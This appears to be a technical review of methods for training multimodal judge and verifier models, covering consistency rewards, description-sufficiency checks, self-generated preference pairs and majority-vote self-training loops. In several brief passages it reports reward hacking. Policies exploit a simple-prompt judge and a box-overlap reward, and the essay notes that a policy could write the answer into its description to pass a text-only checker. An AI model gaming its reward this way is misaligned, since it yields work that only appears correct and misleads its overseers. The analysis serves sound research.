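A judge can keep the image but write down what it sees before it forms an opinion. (It can also mark its evidence with boxes, as OmniVerifier-M1 does.) MJ1, the small judge with which Kumar and colleagues reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, always works in the same order:

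1. It describes each image.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
3. It checks the claims against its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on a set of criteria.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The description comes first because attention to the image may fade as the judge writes.

Kumar and colleagues tested the fixed order by itself on 500 pairs from each of two parts of the benchmark, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without further training. Compared with free reasoning, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. The second gain is only about eight or nine pairs. Training contributed much more, since the base model averages 58.5% on the whole benchmark. They report no comparison with a judge that had the same training but reasoned freely, so it isn't clear how much the fixed order matters after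 training.

The training reward has three parts, for correct format, correct verdict and consistency. The consistency part addresses the model's bias towards whichever response comes first. Before Kumar and colleagues added it, the model chose response A about twice as often as response B, although the two were better equally often.

To compute the reward, a program swaps the two responses, along with the labels A and B in the descriptions, claims and checks the judge has already written. It then deletes the comparison and scores, and the judge writes them again. If the judge preferred A before and now prefers B, it has chosen the same response both times and gets a reward of 1. This reward largely removed the judge's preference for whichever response was labelled A.

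The swap can't reveal a misread image, because the judge doesn't describe the images again. Suppose it wrote that the left cup in image A is upright when it is upside down. After the swap, that image becomes image B but keeps the same description, so the judge will probably reject it again for the same wrong reason. If it does, it gets the full consistency reward. As the reward is defined, the judge earns as much for a wrong verdict that stays the same after the swap as for a right verdict that changes.

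Kumar and colleagues argue that consistency still depends on seeing the image. In a test with the untrained model, verdicts stayed the same after the swap most often with the right image, less often with a blank one, and least often with an image from another question. This is good evidence that the image affects the judge's reasoning, but the test doesn't measure how accurate the descriptions are.

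The judge also sees both responses while it describes the images, so a persuasive response can still influence its description. Self-grounded verification, the two-step method for judging computer agents, avoids this by withholding the agent's run from the judge during the first step.

### Is the description enough to answer the question?

The policy can write the description too. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its descriptions of the image and its conclusions in separate, labelled blocks. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B, then gets the question and the descriptions but not the image. If that model answers correctly, the policy earns a reward for its descriptions.

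This makes it possible to treat reasoning errors and description errors differently. Suppose the policy correctly describes the bars as 38 and 52 but miscalculates the difference and answers 41. The text-only model can get the right answer, 14, from the description, so the error is in the reasoning. If the policy had misread the bars as 38 and 49, the text-only model would get 11, and the error would be in the description.

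When the final answer is wrong, the training adjusts the advantage $A$ for the words in the description:

$$A_{\text{description}}=\begin{cases}A+\alpha_{\text{protect}}\,|A| & \text{if the description is enough}\\ A-\alpha_{\text{punish}}\,|A| & \text{if it isn't}\end{cases}$$

If the advantage is −0.6 and both factors are 0.5 (invented values), a sufficient description gets −0.3 and an insufficient one gets −0.9. Ordinary GRPO would give both −0.6.

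*PEARL* (2025) uses a related gate. It asks the policy separate questions about the image, compares its replies with stored answers, and lets the policy learn from its reasoning only if it passes this perception check. This ties the check to known facts about the image, but a person or a system has to supply them.

The reward for descriptions seems to help where one would expect. These are some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

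| Training | V* | InfoVQA | HRBench | SlideVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Rewards for answer and description, added together | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| The same, with adjusted advantages | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

The first three benchmarks test attention to visual detail, and the full method gains 4 to 7 points on them. About half of that gain comes from the added reward and half from adjusting the advantages. Scores also improve on SlideVQA, which asks about presentation slides, but hardly change on MMMU and MathVista, which depend more on reasoning.

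The method needs an extra model call per attempt, and the separate blocks can lower performance at first. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained model to use the new format, its V* score fell from 71.4 to 68.3.

They also checked the text-only model against people. Three annotators read 979 descriptions and decided whether each one was enough to reach the known answer:

| | People: enough | People: not enough |
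|---|---|---|
| Text-only model: enough | 550 | 44 |
| Text-only model: not enough | 90 | 295 |

The model agreed with the majority of annotators on 86.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.71. It made both kinds of error at almost the same rate, rejecting 90 of 640 sufficient descriptions (14%) and accepting 44 of 339 insufficient ones (13%). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is mainly too cautious, because false negatives make up 9.2% of all items and false positives only 4.5%. But there were more chances for a false negative, because annotators found far more descriptions sufficient than insufficient.

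A sufficient description can still be false. If the policy misreads the bars as 36 and 50, the text-only model subtracts, gets 14 and approves the description. The annotators would approve it too, because they judged only whether the text led to the answer and didn't check it against the image. The reward as defined also allows the policy to write "the difference is 14" in the description, which leaves the text-only model nothing to work out.

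The final answer needs a verifier as well, and here Wang and colleagues compared strict matching with two uses of a language model. One is a simple prompt that asks whether two answers are equivalent. The other is a fixed procedure in which the model identifies the type of answer, extracts it, writes out the reference as a full sentence and then compares the two. They tested all three on 273 difficult pairs of answers and ran each verifier five times:

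| Verifier | Accuracy | Same verdict in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 67.0% | 100% |
| Simple prompt | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Fixed procedure | 91.9% | 92.3% |

Strict matching rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. The test set was built to include many of these, so strict matching would probably do better on ordinary answers. The fixed procedure is clearly better than the simple prompt, and it also led to better results in training. When the simple prompt was the only reward, the policy learned to exploit the judge and scored 38.9 on DUDE, a set of questions about documents, compared with 42.5 with the fixed procedure.

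### Where the perception errors go

It is tempting to assume that these methods solve the perception problem because the final verdict comes from a rule or a text-only model. But a text-only model knows about the picture only what another model has told it. The table shows which component now reads the image and what the main experiments measure about its errors:

| Method | What reads the image | What the experiments measure |
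|---|---|---|
| Argos | Detector, outline and pointing models, video model | The effect on the trained policy, but no error rates for these models |
| ARM-Thinker | The judge, on crops and pages that it selects | Verdicts with and without tools, but not how often it selects the right region or page |
| RLR3 | The models that write the rubric | The scorer's errors compared with the votes of other models, but not the rubric writers' misreadings |
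| MJ1 | The judge, in its opening description | Final verdicts, but not the accuracy of the description |
| Wang and colleagues | The policy, in its own description | Whether the description is enough, but not whether it is true |

So Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do measure an intermediate component, but in both cases it is the one that reads text.

Splitting a verdict among several models can make it less accurate. Suppose a single judge reads a detail correctly 95% of the time. If the task is instead split between rubric writers who read the detail correctly 97% of the time and an extractor that finds the policy's answer correctly 95% of the time, both steps are correct in only about 92% of cases, assuming independent errors.

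Moving the errors can still help training, because it changes how much the policy can influence them. If a rubric writer misreads an image, the mistake is made before the policy answers. It teaches the policy something false about that image, but the policy can't trigger it on other images by choosing its words. The policy has more influence over a detector's errors, because it decides which objects to name and where to point. It has the most influence over errors in a description it writes itself. By this reasoning, RLR3 puts its perception errors where they are safest, in the rubric, provided that the rubric writers read images well.

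The judges differ in how they treat the policy that misreads the bars as 36 and 50 and answers 14. The text-only model accepts the policy's description, and Argos accepts the policy's points if they land on the right bars. RLR3 would catch the error if the rubric included the height of a bar and the rubric writers had read it correctly. MJ1 would catch it if MJ1's own description of the chart was right.

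People could measure these errors directly with a moderate amount of work. If people compared 400 rubric facts or detector outlines with the images and found 5% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The 979 descriptions already have human labels for sufficiency, and annotators who also had the images could have labelled them for accuracy.

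## Can a multimodal base model be turned into its own judge?

A base model can produce training data for a judge even if it doesn't yet judge well. Suppose a photograph shows four dogs, and the model's answer says so. If the model then changes "four dogs" to "five dogs", we know which answer is worse because we know which one was edited. Park and colleagues used the same fact to train judges on altered answers. Bootstrapping means turning a base model into a judge with data that the model or a program produces, without human verdicts.

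The label is correct only if the original answer is correct. Suppose the model counts the dogs correctly in 80% of its answers and is off by one in the rest, and each edit randomly raises or lowers the count by one. In 10% of the pairs, the edit corrects a miscount, so the label favours the wrong answer. In another 10%, both answers are wrong. A judge trained on these pairs learns to treat some of the model's miscounts as correct.

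A judge also can't learn from inserted errors to catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to insert. If every edit changes a number, a colour or a position, the judge gets no practice with answers that leave out the main point or give dangerous advice. Edits can change only what the answer already mentions. If the model overlooks a knife on the table, its answer won't mention the knife, so no pair will test whether the judge sees it.

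### A judge trained on its own altered answers

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained Llama-3.2-11B, a small open vision-language model, in repeated rounds of three stages:

1. **Make pairs.** For an open question, such as a request for a caption, the model writes two answers and inserts errors into one of them. For a question with a short answer, it answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a different answer, chosen at random, becomes the rejected one.
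2. **Judge the pairs.** The current judge compares the two answers and explains its verdict, once in each order. Only explanations from pairs that it judges as expected in both orders go forward, which excludes a judge that simply prefers whichever answer comes first.
3. **Train.** The judge learns to reproduce the explanations and verdicts that passed.

The questions and images came from an existing collection of about 100,000 prompts, without its stored answers. After four rounds, the results on two benchmarks for judges were as follows, with GPT-4o for comparison:

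| Benchmark and category | Before training | After four rounds | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 0.297 | 0.503 | 0.491 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 0.304 | 0.514 | 0.676 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.705 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.658 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.720 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.649 |
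| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 0.317 | 0.329 | 0.668 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, questions about images | 0.565 | 0.689 | 0.872 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0.38 to 0.51 on VL-RewardBench, although the mean of the three categories after training is 0.538. The gain is large, but both final figures are low, because the judge chooses between two responses on both benchmarks and guessing should score about 0.5. On the general and hallucination questions, the judge started well below 0.5 and ended close to it. Training may have removed a harmful bias, such as a preference for longer responses, without making the judge much better at checking images.

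The remaining results fit the idea that a judge learns about the errors in its training data. Safety scores hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues note that they never had the model write harmful answers. The judge's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on one set of captions for unusually varied photographs.

Some of the inserted errors are also easy to spot from the text alone. In one example, the original answer describes a downtown with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys, and the altered answer describes a quiet suburb whose colonial buildings are 10 to 15 storeys high and absorb the moonlight. The main experiments don't test the judge without images, so it isn't clear how much it learned to use them.

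The short-answer pairs have a different weakness, because the filter meant to make the most common answer more reliable does almost nothing for yes-or-no and most multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues keep a question only if at least five of the 16 answers agree. With two possible answers, one always gets at least eight votes, and with four, the rule excludes only an exact 4–4–4–4 split.

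*VideoJudge* applies a similar idea to answers about videos, but uses ratings instead of pairs. A generator receives a video, a question and a target rating, and writes an answer that should deserve that rating. An evaluator then rates the answer, and the developers discard the answer if that rating differs from the target. For the video of a hand setting down three cups, an answer written for a low rating might get the order of the cups wrong.

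On three of four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these answers matched or beat general-purpose models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The evaluator catches answers that miss their target, but a wrong rating passes if the generator and evaluator misread the video in the same way.

### Putting the error into the image

An error can also go into the image or its prompt. This matters for judges of generated images, which have to detect when a picture doesn't match the request. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang et al.) trains such a judge, OmniVerifier-7B, on data from two automated pipelines. Both start with a complex image, either photographed or generated.

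- **Keep the image and change the prompt.** GPT-5 describes only what is clearly visible, which gives a matching prompt. It then adds, removes or alters a detail, which gives a prompt that the image no longer matches.
- **Keep the prompt and change the image.** A program outlines the objects in the image, and an image generator repaints one of them. GPT-5 writes a prompt that describes the original object, so the repainted image should fail it. Repainting a smaller object makes the error harder to find.

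In both pipelines, the data include an explanation of the error. The developers then run another vision-language model, Seed 1.5-VL, on each example ten times and keep only the examples it gets right at least 60% of the time. This should remove many wrong labels, such as an error label on a repainted cup that still looks like the original. It also removes correct examples that are too hard for Seed 1.5-VL, so the judge is never trained on them.

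OmniVerifier-7B therefore did not learn to judge on its own. Its training labels come from how the data was constructed, but stronger models write the prompts and filter the results. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contributes only its attempts during reinforcement learning. The reward depends almost entirely on whether its true-or-false verdict matches the label, so a fixed rule can compute it.

Zhang and colleagues also built ViVerBench, a benchmark of 3,594 yes-or-no verification questions in 16 tasks. Experts made some of the flawed examples by hand, programs generated others, and the rest came from existing datasets. Half of the examples are correct, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for some of the tasks and for the whole benchmark:

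| Task | Before training | OmniVerifier-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.531 | 0.728 | 0.938 |
| Attributes | 0.591 | 0.711 | 0.940 |
| Spatial relations | 0.504 | 0.742 | 0.988 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.961 |
| Counting | 0.467 | 0.566 | 0.918 |
| Static physics | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.929 |
| Charts | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.928 |
| All 16 tasks | 0.570 | 0.653 | 0.932 |

The judge improved most on the kinds of error that the pipelines insert, and it didn't improve on charts or static physics. It did get better at judging bounding boxes, although the pipelines contain no bounding-box task, so some of the skill transfers to tasks it wasn't trained on. In separate experiments, training only on objects or only on spatial relations helped with many other tasks, while training only on mazes helped with almost nothing else.

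A stricter score counts the rejection of a flawed image only if GPT-4.1 finds that the judge's explanation agrees with the known error. Training raised this score from 0.523 to 0.559 overall, less than half of the gain in plain accuracy. On robotics tasks, the trained judge reached more correct verdicts but more often gave the wrong reason, so accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.728 while the stricter score fell from 0.627 to 0.424.

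### Revising an image with the judge's help

If a judge can explain what is wrong with an image, an image generator can use the explanation to fix it. Zhang and colleagues set up a loop in which OmniVerifier-7B either accepts an image or writes an instruction for changing it. For the image of three cups with a bowl between the second and third, the judge might write "move the bowl to the right of all the cups". The generator then edits the image, and this repeats until the judge accepts the result or ten rounds have passed.

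With Qwen-Image as the generator, this loop raised the score on a benchmark of prompts that require reasoning from 55.5 to 59.2. With the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the score was 57.4, so about half of the gain came from the loop itself rather than from training the judge. On a second benchmark, with prompts about colours, numbers and positions, the untrained judge raised the score only from 0.675 to 0.682, while OmniVerifier-7B raised it to 0.718. Judging from the scores, this benchmark appears to have about 280 prompts, so the gain with OmniVerifier-7B is around 12 more correct images.

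Revising one image also worked slightly better than generating ten and using the same judge to pick the best, which gave 58.1 and 0.693. Revising took about 47% as long. But the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts the image, so any flaw the judge can't detect stays in.

### Making the judge mark the error

If a rule checks only the verdict, a judge that guesses "false" for a flawed image earns the full reward. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make such guesses less rewarding by asking the judge to draw a box around the error. A program then scores the explanation by how much this box overlaps with a stored one. When someone has repainted a single object in an image, that object's outline also gives the location of the error.

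The paper compared boxes with written explanations, which a language model scored against a reference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on ViVerBench rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and to 0.670 with written explanations. The two methods are about equally accurate, although the paper describes boxes as better. Boxes are faster, since scoring one takes about a thousandth of the time and each training step is roughly 20% shorter.

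Zhang and colleagues also argue that rule-based scoring prevents reward hacking. That claim is too strong, because a policy in Shen and colleagues' object-detection experiments learned to exploit a reward based on box overlap. The judge here has less opportunity to exploit its reward, but it could still learn to draw boxes of a size that usually overlaps with something.

The way the two rewards combine also matters. In the usual version, the judge gets credit for locating an error only if it also rejects the image, so a judge that tends to accept everything rarely gets feedback about where errors are. The alternative turns each flawed image into two tasks, one asking for a verdict and one asking only for the error's location. This version scored slightly higher on ViVerBench (0.680 versus 0.671).

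These gains are small and hard to interpret. The published comparisons don't include a model that trained for the same time on verdicts alone, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement. Scores for individual tasks also vary a good deal between papers. For example, OmniVerifier-7B has an accuracy of 0.563 on mazes in the paper that introduced it and 0.490 in this one.

### Learning to judge from text first

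Judging involves skills that don't depend on pictures, such as comparing two answers point by point. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, teach these skills with text before they introduce images. Their judge trains in stages:

1. It learns from about 400,000 comparisons of text answers with known preferences. The parts of the model that process images stay frozen.
2. It judges examples in which a caption replaces each image or video, so it still works only with text. A further step trains it to produce the caption and the reasoning itself when it gets the actual image.
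3. It learns from multimodal comparisons with known preferences.

The second and third stages need only about 20,000 examples each, according to the supplement to *MSRL*. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench.

Wang and colleagues present this as a way to improve judges without more multimodal labels, and the results support that. The method replaces expensive preference labels for images with cheaper ones for text. Every stage still depends on preference labels, so it isn't bootstrapping in the strict sense.

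A test in the supplement helps explain the gain. GPT-5 described the images in VL-RewardBench, and the judge from the second stage compared the answers using only the descriptions. Its accuracy reached 75.5%, almost the same as the final judge's with the images. So a judge that reasons well about text can do much of what this benchmark requires if another model describes the images for it. But training on text can't recover details that the vision encoder has lost.

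### When the model supplies its own answers

In a closed loop, the model also supplies the signal for its own training as a policy. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of what can go wrong. It started with a model that had learned from labelled comparisons of answers about videos. In each round, the model wrote two answers to a question, chose the better one, and trained to make the chosen answer more likely.

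With this plain version, the answers grew longer from round to round and began to include claims that the video didn't support. The model seemed to choose answers by how well they read. Ahn and colleagues therefore had it describe the video before judging, and refine the description in later rounds. Its choices then agreed with people's 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the plain version. Because the same model wrote the description, this step could focus the judging on the video but couldn't correct anything the model consistently misread.

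He, Huang and colleagues, in *VisPlay*, don't even need questions. They start with a collection of images and train two copies of one model. The questioner looks at an image and writes a question, and the answerer answers it several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the answers, $c$, measures the answerer's confidence. The questioner earns

$$r = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself. If four of eight answers agree, $c$ is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If seven of eight agree, the reward is only 0.25. The questioner therefore learns to ask questions on which the answerer is divided. The answerer then trains on questions with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75, and it earns 1 for each answer that matches the label.

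The filter also keeps the loop from reinforcing consistent mistakes, though it doesn't correct them. If the answerer misreads an image the same way every time, its confidence is 1, so the filter drops the question.

After three rounds, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 40.4 to 48.6 for one with 7 billion. The gains are probably real, but the details weaken the claim that the loop drives them:

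- Some of the printed averages don't match the scores behind them. For the third model, MiMo-VL-7B, the average appears to rise from 43.6 to 45.7, while the mean of its seven scores falls from 52.4 to 51.3.
- By the same calculation, training on questions from an untrained questioner already produced about half of the gain for the smaller Qwen model and 60% for the larger one.
- HallusionBench contributes more than a third of the gain for both. The smaller model rose from 32.8 to 90.5 on it. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a starting score far below 50 suggests that something other than poor eyesight was wrong, perhaps the form of the answers.

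The labels also became less accurate. He and colleagues had another model check the labels for questions about 200 images, and estimated accuracy fell from 72% in the first round to 65% and then 61%. They attribute the decline to harder questions. The questioner's reward probably contributes, because it favours questions on which the vote is close. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive way to check the data their models produce.

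A later closed loop also includes image generation. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) trains a proposer, a solver and a generator on unlabelled images, and reports gains of 1.9 to 3.6 points on several measures of image understanding. It concludes that the solver's quality limits the training signal.

### What a majority vote can and can't correct

Closed loops often use a majority vote in place of a stored answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about an image nine times, each time independently, and is right with probability $p$. The vote is right if at least five answers are:

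$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.7, the vote is right 90% of the time, but if $p$ is 0.4, it is right only 27% of the time. Voting removes random errors, but it makes a mistake more frequent if the model already makes it most of the time.

Training repeats this effect. Suppose that half of the images are ones the model usually reads correctly and half are ones it usually misreads, and that each round of training brings the model's accuracy to that of the vote:

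| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images it usually reads correctly | 70% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Images it usually misreads | 40% | 27% | 6% |
| Average | 55% | 58% | 53% |

The average improves, then falls below its starting value. By then the model also assigns much higher probability to its misreadings, so further samples will rarely contain the right answer. Real training is slower and less regular, but the example shows why an early gain is weak evidence that a loop will keep working.

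Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. If the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over six different numbers, the right number will usually get the most votes. But models often repeat the same visual mistake. A model that overlooks one of three cups because it is behind another will count two every time. This is also why nine votes hardly improved the judges Hu and colleagues tested.

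Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, tried to make voting less rigid. Their actor answers each question several times, and every answer first gets a reward equal to its share of the votes, $r$. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, then gives each attempt a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. The score changes the reward by a limited factor:

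$$R = r\,(1 + a\,u - b\,v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ each go gradually from 0 to 1, $u$ as $s$ rises above a threshold for high scores and $v$ as $s$ drops below a threshold for low scores. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the largest possible increase and decrease. Answers in the wrong format also receive a penalty.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 (an invented value), so the factor ranges from about 0.5 to 1.5. Five of eight attempts at the sales-chart question give the answer 12, and three give 14, which is correct. If the judge scores the wrong attempts low and the right ones high, the wrong attempts get a reward of 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.31 and the right ones get 0.375 × 1.5 = 0.56, so the correct minority gets the higher reward. If seven attempts give 12 and one gives 14, the rewards are 0.44 and 0.19, so the wrong majority gets the higher reward even with the same scores from the judge. Limiting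 the factor's range reduces the harm a bad judge can do to training, but it also prevents a good judge from overturning a large majority that is wrong.

The table shows accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, for six models:

| Model | Before training | Trained on majority votes | Trained on votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 16.3 |
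| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 |

Majority voting made the weakest model worse, as the calculation would suggest for a model that is usually wrong. But it also slightly lowered the strongest model's score, and it helped several models that were right less than half the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work. That depends on how the right and wrong answers are distributed on each training question, which this table can't show.

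Adding the judge helped all six models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu and colleagues also tested the two signals separately. The model's average score on two benchmarks was 22.7 before training, 24.5 after training with majority votes and 24.2 after training with the judge's scores alone. Combining vote shares with the judge raised the average to 26.9, and also changing how rewards are converted into advantages raised it to 27.6. The judge evidently catches some mistakes that the vote misses, although both come from the same model.

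The method also did nearly as well as training with stored answers. When trained on one set of geometry problems, the model averaged 37.9 over five benchmarks without answers and 37.7 with them. On each of two other training sets, it averaged 37.0 without answers, compared with 37.7 and 37.5 with them. All the benchmarks test mathematics, where a judge can find many mistakes in the reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence for tasks in which most mistakes come from misreading the image.

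### When can a model gain from judging itself?

A model can gain from its own verdicts if judging an output is easier for it than producing one. This is plausible for drawing, since a model may recognize an upside-down cup even if it can't draw one. It is less plausible for reading a chart. If an answer depends on the heights of two bars, a model with no reference answer has to read both bars to check it, just as it would to find it.

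Wu and colleagues found a gain from adding a judge, which gives this condition some indirect support. They didn't test it directly by comparing how often a model answers visual questions correctly with how often it correctly judges answers to the same questions.

In one small test, however, the model being trained would have been a very poor judge of its own plans, even though judging them involves only text. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2026) trains the language model Qwen3-8B to answer spatial questions by writing short programs that call an object detector and other vision tools. A verifier checks whether the model's plan is logical, uses the right properties and positions, and matches the program. On 100 outputs that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched the labels 87% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's matched only 15% of the time. If a match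 requires all four of the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts to be right, coin flips would reach about 6%.

Bootstrapping can also work when the labels come from outside the model's perception, such as from a program that drew the image, an edit at a known place or a stronger model. Marsili and Gkioxari use a stronger model for the images as well. Their detector mistakes baseball caps for helmets, so a vision-language model checks each detected object separately and rejects the wrong ones. The detector then trains on the remaining boxes. OmniVerifier-7B also relies on outside labels, and its results support using them.

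An experiment by Lin and colleagues seems to contradict this. For questions with short answers, they replaced the majority vote with the correct answers from the datasets. On the two most relevant categories, pairs made from votes gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on average than pairs made from correct answers.

The vote did better partly because it produced more training data, and limiting it to the same amount reduced its lead. The filter's design may also matter, because it keeps a pair only if the current judge already agrees with the label. It therefore discards correct labels that contradict the judge, which limits how much the judge can learn from correct answers. With reinforcement learning, a correct label can still change the judge's verdict if some of the judge's attempts reach the right one.

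The remaining possibility is that the model's perception improves between rounds, making later labels better than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training a judge can improve its perception. After Qwen3-VL-8B learned to box errors, it also became better at finding ordinary objects from a description. Its score on the RefCOCO benchmarks rose from 0.831 to 0.847 when the two rewards were combined and to 0.866 when they were separate. But the boxes in its training data were correct from the start, and it was trained for only one round.

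The evidence on closed loops is mixed. In the *VisPlay* experiment, the answerer's accuracy rose from 39% to 49% on the first round's questions and from 36% to 45% on the third round's harder questions. So the model improved on fixed sets of questions while the labels for new questions got worse. These figures don't separate better perception from better reasoning. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model simple questions with known answers about the same images after each round, such as how many cups there are and which way up each one stands.
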